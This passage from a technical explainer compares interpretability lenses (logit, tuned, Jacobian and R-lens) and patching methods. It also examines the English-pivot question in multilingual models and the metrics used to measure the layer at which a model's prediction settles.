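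The approximation holds for small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole vector by J_l, so it leaves out any constant that the later layers add. In the toy model where layer 3 adds (9, 1) to every vector, the Jacobian is the identity because the addition doesn't vary with the input. The readout after layer 2 therefore still favours "the", as with the logit lens, while a tuned lens would give "Paris". If layer 3 instead rotates every vector back by 90 degrees, the Jacobian is exactly that rotation and the lens recovers "Paris". The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in direction but not for constant additions, so it cannot learn the overall token frequencies that help the tuned lens.

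### What the average covers

Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. Within each sequence, they average over the position t where the change is made and over every position t′ from t onwards where it could have an effect. A 128-token sequence has 8,256 such pairs, and t and t′ are the same position in only 128 of them. The effect at the same position may be much larger than at any one later position, but the readout still includes words that a vector makes more likely many tokens later.

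Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a representation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular context. A representation of "Mars" might mainly raise the probability of "red" in one prompt, but its most consistent effect across many prompts is to make the model more likely to say "Mars".

A few details of the calculation differ from the simple formula:

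- The published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, as *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on steering AI agents, makes explicit. If every pair of positions counts equally, this changes only the overall size of the matrix, which the final normalisation removes.
- The average is over derivatives of the residual vector, taken before normalisation. *REVEAL* points out that averaging the derivatives of the logits would be a different operation, because the effect of normalisation depends on the context.
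- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The Jacobian lens is not trained by gradient descent. Computing it takes one backward pass per entry of the residual vector for each sequence, which would be 4,096 passes for Llama 3 8B, though these can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues also tried holding the attention weights fixed, and counting only the effects on the current token or only those on later tokens, and got much the same results.

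### What it reads, and at which layers

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The readout changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers.

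Gurnee and colleagues describe such words as ones the model is disposed to say, now or later. "Seven" was never a plausible next token in that sentence, but the model could have given it if asked. A researcher who treated the Jacobian lens's top word as the model's current next-token prediction would record predictions here that the model may never have made.

Swapping the directions for words in the residual stream gives some evidence that these representations affect what the model does. The researchers told the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the readout just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

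The reported depths are on a scale from 0 to 100. Up to about 38, readouts are mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, they tend to contain relevant concepts, and after that they shift to the next token. In a 32-layer model with the same proportions, the useful range would run from about layer 12 to layer 29. Some models change more gradually, and even within the useful range some top words make no sense to a human reader. A concept that needs more than one token, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate words, if it appears at all.

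The early noise could mean that the first third of the network contains nothing the model could put into words, or that the average derivative is a poor guide so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at this depth without using the lens, by mixing the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual vector changed smoothly with the mixture. From about depth 38, it stayed near the vector for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something in the model seems to change there, but earlier layers could still contain readable content that the lens misses.

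Comparing the matrices themselves across layers can also be misleading. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how information becomes visible to the lens, shows that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each layer and adjust the network to compensate. This changes the size of J_l but not the function the network computes. Readouts are unaffected because the residual-stream vector changes by the opposite factor and normalisation removes any remaining scale factor.

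In an informal attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, described in the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers on one measure. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer below 11,000th in the first layer and about 400th in the ninth. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, and Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough for the lens to beat its rivals on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2's size or age may be a better explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models, and they say they don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure.

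### The skip-ahead objection

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens is "too good at its job". On one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The tuned lens gives "red" from depth 38 onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. The researchers think the tuned lens uses early cues to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind.

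They tested this on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on every set. The tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On multi-step questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigned to the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either of the other lenses.

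The researchers found that at the earliest depths, up to about 33, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there. More exactly, its correction ignores the input, since the residual vector still passes through the matrix. Because the advantage comes from a constant, a better match at these depths is not evidence that the model has begun to predict the particular next token.

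The tests of intermediate concepts are weaker evidence against the tuned lens than they seem. Even a decoder that reproduced the model's final distribution perfectly at every layer would do badly on them, because the target word is deliberately never the output. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to estimate the final distribution, and for that purpose an early "red" is a success. In Gurnee and colleagues' own measurements, the tuned lens was closest to the final distribution at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was further from it than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this distance as an advantage for studying intermediate steps, but it is a serious drawback for studying when a next-token prediction forms.

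The tuned lens also does not rely purely on correlations, given the 0.89 correlation in Pythia 410M. But this only partly answers the objection. "Red" at depth 38 could mean that the layer already contains enough information to determine the answer, or that "red" is a good guess for any question about a colour. Changing the planet to one of a different colour would help distinguish the two. If the early readout stayed "red", it would be a generic guess for colour questions.

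Even if the readout changed with the planet, the matrix might be computing something that the model itself computes only in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues cite research by Hernandez and others in which a single linear map takes a model's representation of a person to the instrument they play, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". That map served only one relation, whereas the tuned lens uses one map per layer for all text, so it probably can't do this for every kind of question, though it may for common ones. An early tuned-lens readout is therefore best taken as evidence that the final answer can be predicted from that layer, which may be possible before the model has computed it.

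### The R-lens

A variant called the R-lens is meant to improve the Jacobian lens in early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the motivation as a concern that errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the last layer. The R-lens changes only how derivatives pass back through the model and leaves the forward pass as it was. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the documentation released with the fitted lenses, lists three changes. The R-lens treats the divisor in normalisation and the gate inside the MLP's activation function as constants, and it halves the derivative through the product of two signals in the MLP.

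These changes make sense because the lens multiplies whole vectors by derivatives. Scaling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the derivative of normalisation along that vector is zero. Multiplying the vector by this derivative therefore gives zero, even though the real output isn't zero. Holding the divisor constant avoids this. For a product a · b, the two first-order terms applied to the full values add up to 2ab, so halving them gives the correct value.

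The developers have released matched pairs of Jacobian lenses and R-lenses for eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and several Qwen models, and report cleaner readouts in early layers. A list of words can look cleaner without being closer to what the model uses, so it matters more whether changing the early-layer directions alters the output as expected.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
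|---|---|---|---|
| What is trained | Nothing | A matrix and an offset per layer, to match the final distribution | Nothing; one matrix per layer comes from averaged derivatives |
| Assumption about later layers | They add nothing that matters to the readout | One affine map can stand in for them in every context | Their average linear response can stand in for them in every context |
| Question it answers | What would the model output if it skipped the remaining layers? | How well can an affine map predict the final distribution from this layer? | Which words does this vector make the model more likely to say, now or later? |
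| Typical failure | Noise or repeated input tokens before the late layers | The final answer appears before the intermediate steps | Noise in early layers, and a poor match to the next token until the last few |

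## When does an intermediate readout count as a prediction?

The statement that a model "predicts 'Paris' at layer 20" can mean three different things:

- Some decoder can recover "Paris" from the layer-20 vector (decodability).
- The model would output "Paris" if it stopped at layer 20 (early output).
- The layers after 20 use something in that vector to produce "Paris" (use).

Decodability needs the least evidence. A decoder has to find "Paris" more often than chance on texts it wasn't trained on. Decodability is also a weak claim because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

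A logit lens readout is by definition what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, since the formula drops the later layers' additions. But nobody trained that shortened model, and the full model may do something else. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave open models short family stories and had them complete a sentence with the right relation, such as "grandson". On stories that chain ten relations, the intermediate readouts of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning were right up to 50% of the time, while its actual output was right only 10% of the time and was often a run of underscores. The researchers attributed this partly to the missing chat template.

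Only an intervention can establish use. Researchers have to change the layer-20 vector and check whether the output changes as the claim implies.

The toy model with the rotated vector shows that one of the claims can be true when another is false. Its layer-2 vector is (−5, 12). A rotation recovers "Paris" from it, and layer 3 uses it to produce "Paris", but the early output would be "the". Conversely, if later layers erased the layer-20 signal for "Paris" and fetched the same answer again from another position, the early output at layer 20 would be "Paris" even though the model did not use that signal.

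### How a decoder can mislead

A trained decoder can compute something that the model has not computed yet. Suppose a vector stores whether a sentence is in the past tense and whether its subject is plural. Researchers could train a probe, which is a small classifier, on such vectors. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to compute whether exactly one of the two is true, even if the model never combines them. A linear probe can't compute this. This is one reason Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works.

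Hewitt and Liang check a probe by training the same probe on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 5 points, and most of its success may come from its own capacity. The tuned lens is affine, so it can't do much computing itself, but it can still produce an answer before the model has done the intermediate steps.

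The plain logit lens has the opposite weakness. It misses information in directions that have little direct effect on the logits, such as those in Llama 2's "dark subspace", even if later layers use it.

Normalisation can also make a small part of the vector dominate the readout. In Llama-2-70B, the residual stream has 8,192 entries and the rows of the unembedding have an average length of 1.52. Suppose a middle-layer vector has length 10 and a component of 1 along the row for "flower", and assume for simplicity that the rest of the vector has no effect on the logits. The "flower" component then makes up 1% of the vector's squared length.

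RMSNorm, with γ set to 1, scales the vector to length √8192, or about 90.5, so the component grows from 1 to 9.05. The logit for "flower" is 9.05 × 1.52 ≈ 13.8. If the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary each have a logit of zero, "flower" gets a probability of 0.97. Without normalisation, its logit would be 1.52 and its probability about 1 in 7,000.

Such a readout is also fragile. With a component of 0.5 instead of 1, the probability of "flower" would be 0.03. If the next layer added 2 units along the row for the Chinese word for "flower", the probability of that word would rise above 0.999. A low entropy at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the model has settled on its next token.

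Words that take more than one token also make readouts harder to interpret. If a readout's top token is "photo", the model may go on to write "photo" or "photoperiodism", an example from Barez and colleagues. The token "an" is common in English, French and German, so it doesn't identify a language. One word can also start with different tokens. Suppose a readout gives "Katze" (German for "cat") a probability of 0.3, its fragment "Kat" 0.3 and "Hund" ("dog") 0.4. The top token is "Hund", but the probabilities of the two tokens that can begin "Katze" add up to 0.6.

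Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin any accepted translation, and compare only token sets that don't overlap. This still can't separate words that two languages spell the same way, such as "water" in English and Dutch.

### The English word in the middle of Llama-2

The best-known case where this question matters is the Llama-2 experiment in which "flower" appeared in the intermediate readouts as the model translated from French to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama-2 works internally in English when neither the prompt nor the answer is English. Nearly 90% of its training text was English, and only 0.13% was Chinese.

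Each prompt had one obvious next word. Besides translation, the tasks were repetition, in which the model had to copy a word, and cloze, in which it had to fill a gap in a sentence. The 139 Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation could be read directly from the logit lens. The German, French and Russian sets excluded words that shared an initial token with the English version.

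In translation into Chinese, Llama-2-70B went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how closely a vector lines up with the unembedding's rows, relative to how closely those rows line up with each other. So in the middle phase, as in the normalisation example, the readouts gave an English word high probability while the vector pointed mostly in directions that have little to do with any word.

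One interpretation is that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and the English word is closer to that concept than the Chinese word is because the model was trained on so much English. English would then be a bias in the representation rather than a separate step in the translation. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the Chinese output would have removed the English phase they wanted to study.

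Tokenisation may explain some of the effect. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word or faster, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The English-first pattern was weaker in languages with more single-token words.

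In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for the stronger reading. They had four large models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readouts. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs appeared in English far more often than words such as "the" and "of", at least in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B.

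They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the residual stream, and vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the output language. This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the readouts. But English vectors might work better just because the model represents topics more cleanly in the language it handles best. That would fit a shared concept space with an English bias equally well.

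Dumas and colleagues tested directly whether the model uses the information in a residual vector. They used activation patching, which copies the vector from one run of a model into another. In their example, Llama-2-7B translates "book" from German to Italian in one run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the other. They copied the vector at the last position from the Italian run into the Chinese run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

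Up to layer 11, the copy made no difference, and the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and after that "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language therefore enters the last position's vector around layer 12, several layers before the concept does.

The English readouts begin around the middle of this 32-layer model, when the vector already encodes the output language in a form that later layers use but the unembedding doesn't pick up. So the readout at layer 20 may well be "lemon" in English, even though the vector already encodes Chinese as the output language.

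In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average where the model stores the word to be translated. The model translated the concept better with this average than with a vector from a single prompt, and the same happened in several other models. They conclude that the models represent concepts independently of language. The result does count against separate concepts for each language, since averaging those should have blurred the concept. It does less to rule out an English pivot, because five vectors that already represented the concept in English would average just as well.

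The order of events seems to differ between models and tasks. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took text segments that the base version of Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last position's vector from good runs into bad ones. As a control, they copied vectors from good runs on unrelated segments.

When the good run was translating into English, copying its vector at layer 16 of 34 switched the output to English, but a vector from an unrelated segment worked just as well. The matching segment's vector did not work better until layer 17. Content also began to transfer at layer 17 in a reading-comprehension test. Copying the vector from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with vectors from other questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

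The good run's instruction to write English could be what causes the switch at layer 16. Qian and Scherrer instead interpret the switch as a default to English, because a specific non-English target takes effect only at layer 24. If they are right, Gemma favours English before it has any content to express, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it first finds the English word and then translates it.

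They also found a case where information could be decoded but was not used. Individual features of the later vectors clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the vector at the last position did not change which language the model wrote. The model might take that information from other positions.

The result also depends on the decoder. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors in up to 12 models. The logit lens gave more English than the other two. The tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, perhaps because its training pulls readouts towards the final output. The third method fits a cluster to each language's vectors at each layer and checks which cluster a new vector belongs to, without decoding any words.

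Some of the English signal seems to come from the models themselves. Under the same first-token scoring, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B, and the weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

Together, these results suggest that models trained mostly on English use a representation that is shared across languages but biased towards English. The logit lens shows that Llama-2 would output the English word if it stopped in its middle layers, but it doesn't show that this word is the model's prediction or a necessary step towards the Chinese one.

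### Putting a vector into a neutral prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use patching as a decoder, with the model itself turning the vector into words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the vector at the layer and position of interest.
2. Transform the vector if necessary, for example to fit it into a different model.
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains a placeholder.
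4. Replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one at a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run.

Patchscopes reads next-token predictions with a prompt that repeats unrelated items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and inserts the hidden vector being studied in place of the question mark. The pattern encourages the model to name whatever the vector represents. The logit lens is a special case of this framework, in which one inserts the vector unchanged at the last layer.

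On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, from layer 10 upwards, this method matched the model's final top token more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. Below layer 10, all three did badly. The comparison may be a little unfair to the tuned lens, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted theirs to the final vector by linear regression instead of training it to match the final distribution.

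Other prompts can extract facts from a vector. When the vector for a country's name was inserted into a prompt about currencies, GPT-J produced the right currency 51% of the time, compared with 18% for a trained linear probe. The scoring favored GPT-J, because it counted a success if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens with at least one choice of insertion layer, while the probe was scored on a single answer.

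The remaining layers still run, so they can add information that the vector didn't contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that no further information from the source text can get in. If a layer-10 vector yields "Paris", that vector and the layers above it are enough to produce the answer. The vector may contain "Paris" itself, or only "the capital of France", which the later layers then resolve to "Paris". Barez and colleagues add that an inserted vector can put the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches, so information can also get lost or distorted.

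A Patchscope is a powerful test of whether information can be decoded from a hidden state, but it has some of the problems of a powerful probe. It can't show that the model used that information in the original run, because it changes the context in which the later layers work.

### Removing and weakening parts of the computation

Removing every layer after layer 20 gives exactly the logit lens readout at that layer, so it can't serve as an independent check on the lens. Removing only some of the later layers is more informative, as is damping them, which means multiplying what each layer adds to the residual stream by a factor between 0 and 1. Damping should make little difference if the later layers only carry forward a prediction that is already in place, but it should change the output if they are still building it.

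In the toy model, layer 3 adds (9, 1) to the layer-2 vector (3, 4). With layer 3 at zero strength, "the" is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.61. "Paris" overtakes it once layer 3 runs at more than one eighth of its strength, and has a probability of 0.59 at one quarter. The readout after layer 2 therefore ranks "the" first, but a small change to the state would put "Paris" first.

Curth and colleagues summarise experiments by Csordás and others, who found that layers in the second half of a model add much less to the residual stream than earlier ones, and that skipping them has a smaller effect on predictions. The size of that effect is hard to interpret, because other layers can compensate for the skipped one (self-repair), which makes the effect smaller, and the next layer can receive an input unlike those in training, which can make it larger. Causal measures also sometimes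 disagree with raw readouts, as they did for Llama in a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models.

Researchers can also leave the layers alone and remove one piece of information from the vector. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, they find the direction w that a linear probe relies on and subtract the part of the vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

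Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (0, 2), the toy model's row for "the", gives (3, 0). Layer 3 turns that into (12, 1), and the final probability of "Paris" rises from 0.81 to 0.93, so the model did not need the word that led at layer 2. The result is harder to interpret in a real model, because if the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if it changes, the removal may have damaged something else along the same direction. The causal test of the tuned lens on Pythia followed the same logic, with directions chosen for their effect on the lens.

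### What the untrained lens is good for

The plain logit lens is still useful. Curth and colleagues chose it over the tuned lens because they wanted to measure how close the residual stream is, at each layer, to a state from which the output layer can read the answer directly. A tuned lens would hide this because it compensates for what later layers will do.

The untrained lens is the right tool for that question. If it fails to decode a vector that contains the answer in another form, that failure is part of the measurement, because the vector is not yet ready for the output layer. The normalisation problem remains, because the lens can read a vector with high confidence even when later layers could easily overturn the result. That is a reason to check whether a readout stays the same in later layers, and to look at more than its top token.

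Curth and colleagues also ran a causal test, because the lens can't show when the last position receives the information it needs. They changed one relation in a family story so that the model's answer changed, for example from "brother" to "uncle". Then they copied the vector at one layer and position from the original run into the changed run and measured how much this restored the original answer.

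Suppose "brother" leads "uncle" by 3 logits in the original run and trails it by 2 in the changed run. If the inserted vector puts "brother" ahead by 2, it has recovered 4 logits of the 5-logit difference between the runs, a score of 0.8. A score near 1 at layer 20 of the last position would mean that the information about the changed relation has already arrived there, whether or not the lens shows "brother".

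The same distinction applies when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If the logit lens converges later in the tuned model, that model's intermediate vectors take more layers to become readable by its own output layer. The information behind the prediction could still arrive as early as in the base model but stay longer in a form the output layer can't read. Tuning can also change the final normalisation and the unembedding, which determine what is readable, so later convergence need not come from the intermediate layers alone.

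## How is the depth at which a model settles measured?

Measures of settling reduce the readouts at a token position to a curve over depth or a single layer number. Some compare whole distributions and others follow only the top token, so they can give different results for the same run. Several also depend on how confident the final prediction is. This makes it harder to compare base and tuned models, because tuning tends to make models more confident.

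### Distance from the final distribution

The convergence gap at layer l is

KL(p_l ‖ p_L) = Σ p_l · ln(p_l / p_L)

where p_l is the readout at layer l and p_L is the same model's final distribution. Because the formula compares each model only with itself, two models that predict different tokens can both have a gap of zero.

The gap between a layer's readout and the model's final distribution depends on both. Suppose two models have the same readout at layer 20, with probabilities of 0.50 for "Paris", 0.30 for "the" and 0.20 for "a". If the final probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in the first model and 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in the second, the second model has the larger gap at layer 20.

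| | Ends at (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | Ends at (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(layer ‖ final), nats | 0.021 | 0.830 |
| KL(final ‖ layer), nats | 0.021 | 0.495 |
| Final entropy, nats | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Final margin, logits | 0.88 | 3.46 |

Both models rank "Paris" first at layer 20 and at the end, yet the second model's gap is about 39 times as large. The difference comes from the runners-up, "the" and "a". The layer-20 readout gives them a combined probability of 0.50, and the second model's more confident final prediction cuts each to a tenth of its earlier value, which adds 0.50 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats to the gap. The "Paris" term subtracts 0.32 nats. The larger gap correctly reflects that the second model's later layers have more left to change, but a more confident final prediction is enough to produce it, even if both models found their top token at the same layer.

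Reversing the KL divergence changes which mistakes count most, though confidence affects the result in either direction. KL(layer ‖ final) weights each token by its probability in the readout, so it grows when the readout gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely in the final distribution. KL(final ‖ layer) grows when the readout gives too little probability to tokens that are likely in the final distribution. The tuned lens is trained to minimise KL(final ‖ layer), while Zhou measures KL(layer ‖ final), so a tuned lens is not fitted to the exact quantity used for the convergence gap.

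KL(layer ‖ final) is also sensitive to very small final probabilities. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) stores only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and assigns missing tokens a floor probability of 10⁻⁹. If a layer's readout gives a probability of 0.10 to a token missing from the final layer's list, that token alone adds about 0.10 × ln(10⁸) = 1.84 nats to the KL. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ it would add 1.15 nats, so part of the measured gap comes from the choice of floor.

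### Following the top token

Commitment depth is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same as the final one:

c = min { l : top(p_k) = top(p_L) for every k ≥ l }

Commitment depth is also called the settling layer, commitment layer or saturation event. In the worked example, both models could have a commitment depth of 20 or less, whatever their final confidence.

Commitment depth ignores the size of the lead. If "Paris" leads from layer 12 to layer 30, trails "the" by 0.001 at layer 31 and leads again at layer 32, the commitment depth is 32. Near-ties like this are more likely when the model ends up uncertain, so low confidence can make commitment look late. High confidence, however, enlarges the KL gap. A confident tuned model could therefore seem to settle later than its base model by KL but earlier by commitment depth.

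*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* mainly uses a more lenient measure, the first layer at which the eventual output token reaches a chosen rank, such as first place. The token may later lose that rank, so the researchers also recorded the last layer at which it reaches the rank, and found a similar pattern. The first such layer is especially hard to interpret for common words. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens ranks one of the ten most frequent tokens first in more than 75% of first-layer readouts. If the output token is "the", it may reach first place at layer 1 only because the lens ranks "the" first for many unrelated sentences.

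Counting the changes still to come gives another view. The number of later top-1 changes is

N_l = Σ 1[top(p_k) ≠ top(p_{k+1})], for k from l to L − 1

where the bracket is 1 if the top token changes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the top tokens over five layers are "the", "Paris", "the", "Paris", "Paris". The commitment depth is 4, and three changes follow layer 1. The sequence "the", "the", "the", "Paris", "Paris" has the same commitment depth but only one change. The count therefore distinguishes a single late switch from repeated alternation, though it still treats a switch between near-equal tokens as a full change, and a model with more layers has more chances to switch.

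Researchers can also measure the share of positions at which a given layer's top token differs from the final one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* calls this the decision flip rate. If the rate is 30% at layer 20, 70% of positions already have the final top token, but some of those may lose it and regain it in later layers.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence are more informative together. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models of protein sequences. If the top token already matches the final layer's while the KL divergence is still falling, the later layers are mostly adjusting the probabilities.

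### Movement between neighbouring layers

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses the measure to find turning points in written chains of reasoning and explains its advantages. Swapping p and q doesn't change the result, which never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. KL(p ‖ q), by contrast, grows without limit as q's probability approaches zero for a token that has nonzero probability under p.

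To track changes in the readout, researchers compute JS(p_l, p_{l+1}) for each pair of neighbouring layers, as *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does for models that take images as well as text. A value near zero means that the readout barely changes between those two layers, but it may still be far from the final distribution. In Llama-2's translations into Chinese, for example, a pause on the English word would look like settling. Small changes across many layers can also add up to a large one.

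Zhou uses this divergence and the number of later top-1 changes as "endpoint-free" checks on the convergence gap. The paper's methods section describes them as comparing the base and tuned models at the same layer, while its results refer to movement from layer to layer within each model. The names of the measures fit only the second description, and a same-layer comparison between models would not show when either model settles.

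These checks don't use the final distribution as a reference, but they still depend on final confidence. A model that ends at 0.95 has further to move than one that ends at 0.60, so it will tend to move more at some point in the layers. If the readout in the worked example came from the next-to-last layer, the last step would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.005 nats in the first model and 0.142 in the second.

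### Entropy and margin by layer

Layerwise entropy and margin measure how concentrated each readout is, but not which token it favours. In Llama-2's middle layers, entropy is low while the top word is in the wrong language, so a fall in entropy does not show that the readout matches the model's output. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, found similar commitment depths in base and tuned models but very different entropies at layer 16.

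Truncated records distort entropy too. Hu's data include only 256 tokens per layer, so entropy can't exceed ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats, less than half the maximum for Llama 3's full vocabulary. The flattest early readouts therefore look more concentrated than they are.

### Choosing a threshold

Applying a threshold to any of these curves gives one layer per token. With a KL threshold of 0.1 nats, the first model in the worked example has settled by layer 20, but the second has not.

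Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's readout and the final distribution, with a threshold of 0.5. They also tried 0.75, so they must be measuring divergence in bits, where the maximum is 1. At each layer they take the smallest divergence reached so far, which is meant to make the definition strict but doesn't, because one brief dip below the threshold is enough. If the divergences over six layers are 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, their formula gives layer 2, although the divergence stays below 0.5 only from layer 5.

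Chen and colleagues then calculate the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers and correlate it with accuracy. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.869. When they replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL(final ‖ layer), the correlation became −0.698. On a second competition, the same replacement lowered it from 0.895 to 0.409.

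They suggest that flat early readouts can make the KL divergence artificially small. That doesn't fit this direction of KL, since a uniform readout over gpt-oss's 201,000 tokens would be about 12 nats from a final prediction that gives one token all the probability. A simpler possibility is that they kept the threshold at 0.5 for both measures, which is much stricter for a divergence with no upper limit. Each correlation also uses only five groups of answers. Still, a result that changes sign with the choice of divergence should be checked with more than one measure and threshold.

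A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture, which makes its layer numbers hard to compare across architectures. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* uses a relative tolerance, taking the first layer at which the answer's log-probability is within 10% of its full range from the final value. If the log-probability rises from −12 to −0.2, the tolerance is 1.18, so the answer counts as locked in at a probability of 0.25 even though it ends at 0.82. Zhou reports threshold-based depths only as summaries of the full curves, which is safer than relying on one cut-off.

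### Matching positions by their endings

The confidence problem is large enough to matter. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates that alignment tuning typically reduces the effective number of next-token choices by a factor of two to five, and by up to ten at the start of an answer. Endpoint matching is meant to remove this difference in confidence by comparing the models only at positions where their final distributions are similarly confident. Zhou matches on the top token's probability, the entropy and the margin.

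For part of the analysis, Zhou names the method as CEM, or coarsened exact matching. It normally works as follows:

1. Divide each of the three quantities into ranges, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for the top probability.
2. Sort every position from both models into a cell according to its three ranges.
3. Discard any cell that has positions from only one model.
4. Compare the convergence gaps within the remaining cells, then average over cells with the same weights for both models.

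The two endings in the worked example would fall into different cells, so neither would serve as a match for the other.

Retention is the share of positions kept after matching. Zhou's lowest retention in the main analysis was 0.796, so matching discarded up to about a fifth of the positions. The matched result doesn't cover these positions, where one model's endings had no counterpart in the other.

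The standardised mean difference shows how well the matching worked:

SMD = (tuned mean − base mean) / standard deviation

The largest standardized mean difference (SMD) Zhou reports for the main analysis is 0.057, which means the averages were nearly equal. For example, the SMD would be 0.057 if the matched positions had mean final entropies of 1.25 and 1.20 nats and a standard deviation of 0.88. In a later test on text written by the base models, the largest SMD was 0.155, which exceeded the limit Zhou had set in advance.

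Positions that are well matched on these three quantities may still differ in difficulty. A base model may reach 95% confidence only on easy tokens, while its tuned version also reaches it on harder ones. Matching by confidence would then compare the base model's easy tokens with a harder set for the tuned model, which could make the tuned model seem to settle later. Requiring both models to be similarly confident at the same position in the same text would reduce this problem but discard more data.

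### Giving both models the same text

If two models being compared each write their own answer, they soon predict from different contexts. Hu had six models generate text from prompts without a chat template, always choosing the most probable token. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048, while a model that DeepSeek trained further from the same base used 311. The base model also had the smallest share of late-settling tokens among the six, but it was predicting repetitive text. Repetition could make tokens settle earlier or later, since GPT-2 recognised a repeated "plasma" only in its last layers.

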